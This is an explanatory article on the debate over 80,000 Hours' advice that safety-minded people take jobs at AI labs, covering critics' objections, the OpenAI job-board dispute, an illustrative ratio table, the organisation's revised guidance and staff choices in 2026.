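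Another commenter, John Maxwell, gave a more concrete reason for having safety-minded people at the labs than the one Wiblin described. He wrote that computer security has made progress through attention to practical details, with little help from grand theories. If AI safety is similar, people who know exactly how the newest algorithms work are the most likely to notice a fault.

### What the critics say the advice did

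Critics argued that the advice gave talented staff and a reputation for responsibility to companies that were racing each other. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) wrote that OpenAI seemed to have contributed substantially to the current race, and suggested it might have used effective altruism as a "lukewarm ally it could exploit". These were opinions that the post did not try to prove.

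Others in the same discussion blamed 80,000 Hours more directly. Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, compared the organization to a credit rating agency that will not publish bad ratings. He thought the movement had made the same mistake with Sam Bankman-Fried and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. He also compared working at OpenAI to working for a large tobacco company in the hope of reducing the harm it does. A commenter called yanni kyriacos thought 80,000 Hours was steering very young people into workplaces where they would face great pressure to conform, for instance by sharing safety findings with capabilities teams. None of them offered evidence about what had happened to people who took the advice.

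In May 2023 Remmelt, a longstanding critic, complained to 80,000 Hours staff about jobs on their board that had little to do with safety, including IT support at OpenAI and product management at Anthropic. By Remmelt's account, the staff removed one job, pointed to their published articles and eventually stopped answering. They did not dispute that the board listed such jobs. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours wrote in February 2024 that a non-safety job at a lab could be the best step for some readers, and that this was the core reason for listing them.

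80,000 Hours has provided some of the strongest evidence against relying on staff to influence labs from within. Seven people left OpenAI in 2021 to start Anthropic, partly because of disagreements about safety. OpenAI later promised a fifth of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team, but reportedly did not deliver it. Several senior members of the team left in the spring of 2024, including Leike, who had encouraged podcast listeners to apply to DeepMind six years earlier, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company, which stopped outsiders from learning how much influence its safety staff had.

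These events show that safety staff at OpenAI had less power than the advice had assumed, but not that they achieved nothing. 80,000 Hours credits Anthropic with prompting OpenAI and DeepMind to adopt their own versions of its "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety rules that become stricter as models become more powerful. Critics can answer that Anthropic is also another competitor in the AI race.

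The claim that recruits drifted into capabilities research is plausible but largely undocumented. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety jobs try for other roles. But the critics named no one who had switched, and the plan-change figures do not show how many readers did.

The work of Christiano and Ziegler shows why such a count would be difficult. The method that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Ziegler later helped apply it to language models. Many people regard it as a safety technique because it makes models follow human wishes more closely. It also makes them more useful, and 80,000 Hours accepts that it has arguably sped up the whole field. Supporters and critics can therefore agree on what Ziegler did and still disagree about whether he was an exemplary safety engineer or someone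 who helped the race.

The complaint that labs left academic safety research short of people has the least support. Leike noted that professors were leaving for industry, and 80,000 Hours says that government institutes cannot match company pay. But companies were hiring machine learning researchers of every kind, and nobody has shown how many of them would otherwise have worked on safety at a university. A related worry, that a researcher who makes a discovery inside a company may not be free to publish it, is easier to defend.

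### Equal numbers on each side

Defenders reply that safety-minded recruits are a small addition to a large industry. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. One more person working on capabilities would add about a six-thousandth to that number, but might later lead a new area of safety research. The adviser said this reasoning did not apply to large labs or funders. An organisation that advises thousands of people falls somewhere between an individual recruit and a large lab or funder.

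In an invented example with larger numbers, 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and 500 recruits join each group. The last two rows of the table also assume that dangerous AI will arrive once capabilities work totals 100,000 person-years.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researchers | 10,000 | 10,500 | 5% more |
| Safety researchers | 1,000 | 1,500 | 50% more |
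| Capabilities researchers for each safety researcher | 10 | 7 | 30% fewer |
| Time until dangerous AI | 10 years | 9.5 years | About 6 months less |
| Safety work done by then | 10,000 years | 14,300 years | 43% more |

Defenders of the advice look at the amount of safety work and its ratio to capabilities work. Both improved even though half the recruits went to capabilities, and both would keep improving unless more than ten people joined capabilities for each one who joined safety.

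Critics focus on the lost six months. If Wiblin was right in 2017 that some insights can only come one after another, extra researchers working in parallel cannot make up the time. Governments would also have six months less to prepare. How much this matters depends on whether a general acceleration is harmful, as Bensinger thought, or makes little difference to the long run, as Christiano thought.

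The improvement comes entirely from the 500 people who joined safety. If the others had stayed out of AI, there would have been 15,000 years of safety work and no lost time. The ratio is a reason to accept that some recruits will end up in capabilities, but not to send them there. Defending that choice requires arguing, as Christiano did, that a field with more conscientious people will make better decisions.

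The example treats all researchers as equal, but if only 2,000 people did the work that brought dangerous AI closer, 500 more would cut the ten years to eight, and the gain in safety work would fall to 20 per cent. Some safety jobs might also be capabilities jobs in practice. Even so, the ratio would improve if at least a fifth of the 500 safety recruits actually worked on safety.

A recruit would also make less difference if the company could have hired someone equally good. 80,000 Hours does not think this justifies taking a harmful job. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, and high salaries suggest that companies are short of people. The organisation uses similar reasoning to argue that one good safety researcher matters, so its position is at least consistent.

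### OpenAI on the job board

On 3 July 2024, Raemon asked 80,000 Hours to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI. Raemon's reasons included the company's broken promise to its superalignment team, the agreements that silenced former staff, and statements by former board member Helen Toner that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had misled the board. Raemon accepted that a few people might do good there, but thought they would need unusual skill and a clear plan, and that a job board was the wrong way to find them. Raemon later guessed that only the top 0.5% of effective altruists could hold on to their own judgement well enough to make working there worth considering.

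Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied within two hours. He too had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise safety. About a month earlier, the staff had cut the board's OpenAI listings to jobs in information security and direct safety work, a small share of what the company advertised. He thought these jobs were useful even at a reckless company. Even if OpenAI did not care about safety, he thought, the world would be better off if nobody stole its models. He said the board recommended roles without endorsing the organisations that offered them.

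They disagreed most about how to tell real safety work from public relations. Raemon thought there was a 60 per cent chance that one job advertised for an alignment researcher was really a capabilities job. Barnes relied on the team's description of its aims, which he did not expect to be a straightforward lie. He said he would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research for about a year or weakened its stated aims. This was a reasonable test, but Raemon did not see why anyone should trust the descriptions in the meantime, since OpenAI had already broken a written promise about safety work.

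A commenter, Elizabeth, asked whether anyone who would do good safety work at OpenAI needed 80,000 Hours to tell them the company was hiring. Jeff Kaufman, who had defended listing harmful employers when a particular job there was valuable, conceded that probably nobody did. He saw little value in the OpenAI safety listings but also little harm, unless many readers were newcomers who took a listing as a promise that the job would do good.

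There was some evidence that readers misunderstood the board. In an informal Twitter poll, 55 per cent of about 140 respondents had not known that it mixed high-impact jobs with others meant only to build career capital, and thought this was important. The respondents chose to take part, so the true share might be quite different. The person who ran the poll thought changes in 2023 had mostly solved the problem, but wrote in August 2026 that the board was misleading again. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested dividing the board into two sections, one for employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to stand behind and one for everything else.

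The staff kept the listings and changed the description of OpenAI beside them.

| Date | Description of OpenAI on the job board |
|---|---|
| Before 5 July 2024 | A "leading" company that was in the news because of its safety work |
| 5 July 2024 | 80,000 Hours "recommends" specific positions there, but not necessarily others |
| 8 August 2024 | 80,000 Hours "posts" specific opportunities, with links to concerns about doing harm and about the company's treatment of staff |

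Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, welcomed the August version but wanted a clearer warning that OpenAI had threatened to take back shares its staff had already earned. Raemon called it an improvement. Remmelt was less impressed, noting that the board still listed 33 jobs at Anthropic and that the first group of safety researchers had left OpenAI three years before the board's staff tightened its listings.

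### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours' general advice changed in the same months. The first version of its review of lab jobs, published in June 2023, also covered jobs outside safety and listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance, security and standards among the benefits. Its *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, as it stood in May 2024, listed the difficulty of getting the jobs as the first drawback.

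The staff rewrote the article in August 2024 and now list the risk of speeding up dangerous AI first among the drawbacks. They say the hope of influencing a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join one. Their overall recommendation is "it's complicated". They think a lab job is the best option for some readers and that other lab jobs could be extremely harmful.

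| Jobs the article favours | Jobs it advises most readers to avoid |
|---|---|
| Technical safety research and engineering | Research and engineering to make models more powerful |
| Some governance research and advocacy | Business, product, marketing and fundraising |
| Writing and running a company's safety policies | Communications and design |
| Protecting models from theft | General operations, sales and HR |

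Readers may make an exception for the second column if they trust a company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed. The staff think that, among kinds of capabilities work, building larger models speeds up AI the most, while adapting finished models or building applications matters less. They allow that progress now might prevent a more sudden jump later, when companies have more computing power in reserve.

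This is stricter than what Wiblin said in 2019. The article's rule of thumb is to avoid work whose main effect is to bring powerful AI closer. The staff are also wary of taking a harmful job now to do more good later, though they do not rule it out. Olsson's first job at OpenAI, on game-playing programs, would probably break the rule, though it helped her get to Google Brain.

The staff advise anyone who joins a lab to keep friends outside the company, save enough money to leave, and watch for changes that remove the job's original purpose. They warn that colleagues may change a person's views for bad reasons and that high pay may lead people to stay too long. They suggest government institutes, non-profit research organisations and university groups as alternatives. These were much scarcer in 2018.

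The advice draws on three surveys of people the staff consider experts, some of whom warned against working at the companies at all. The staff say that many of the questions remain highly debated and that they have probably missed something. They also disclose that Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This gives readers a reason to check the organisation's judgement of particular companies, though it does not show that the funder influenced the article, which is critical of the whole industry.

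### Staying or leaving in 2026

By autumn 2026, the argument had shifted to what safety-minded people already working at the labs should do. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic on 9 September because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. On 22 October, according to 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026), Wiblin told lab staff to ask whether their current project was their best chance to delay recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, or to make it safer. If it was not, he said, they should "move immediately".

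Advice on influencing AI companies from within had become more confrontational. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin urged staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak out. He thought this worked because many employees want to do the right thing and companies are afraid of losing them. His own example also shows the risk. OpenAI had just dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in simultaneous meetings, giving each a different reason. The company later referred to a larger breach of trust but would not say what it was, and Wiblin suspected that the stated reasons were a pretext.

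Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* proposed unions as a way to reduce that risk. American law protects workers who act together over their working conditions, and a dozen leading researchers would be almost impossible to replace. Staff at rival companies could also agree to slow down together, because negotiations between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between their employers. The best new argument for the old advice to take lab jobs is that this plan needs many safety-minded researchers inside the companies, though they must also be willing to strike.

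The case for taking a neutral job first and moving to safety later has weakened. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, the 80,000 Hours presenter Luisa Rodriguez told listeners who had been building career capital that 2027 might be the last year when most people could make a difference. She admitted that such predictions are difficult and that there might be more time. An engineer who believes her has little reason to spend two years on ordinary AI products before switching.
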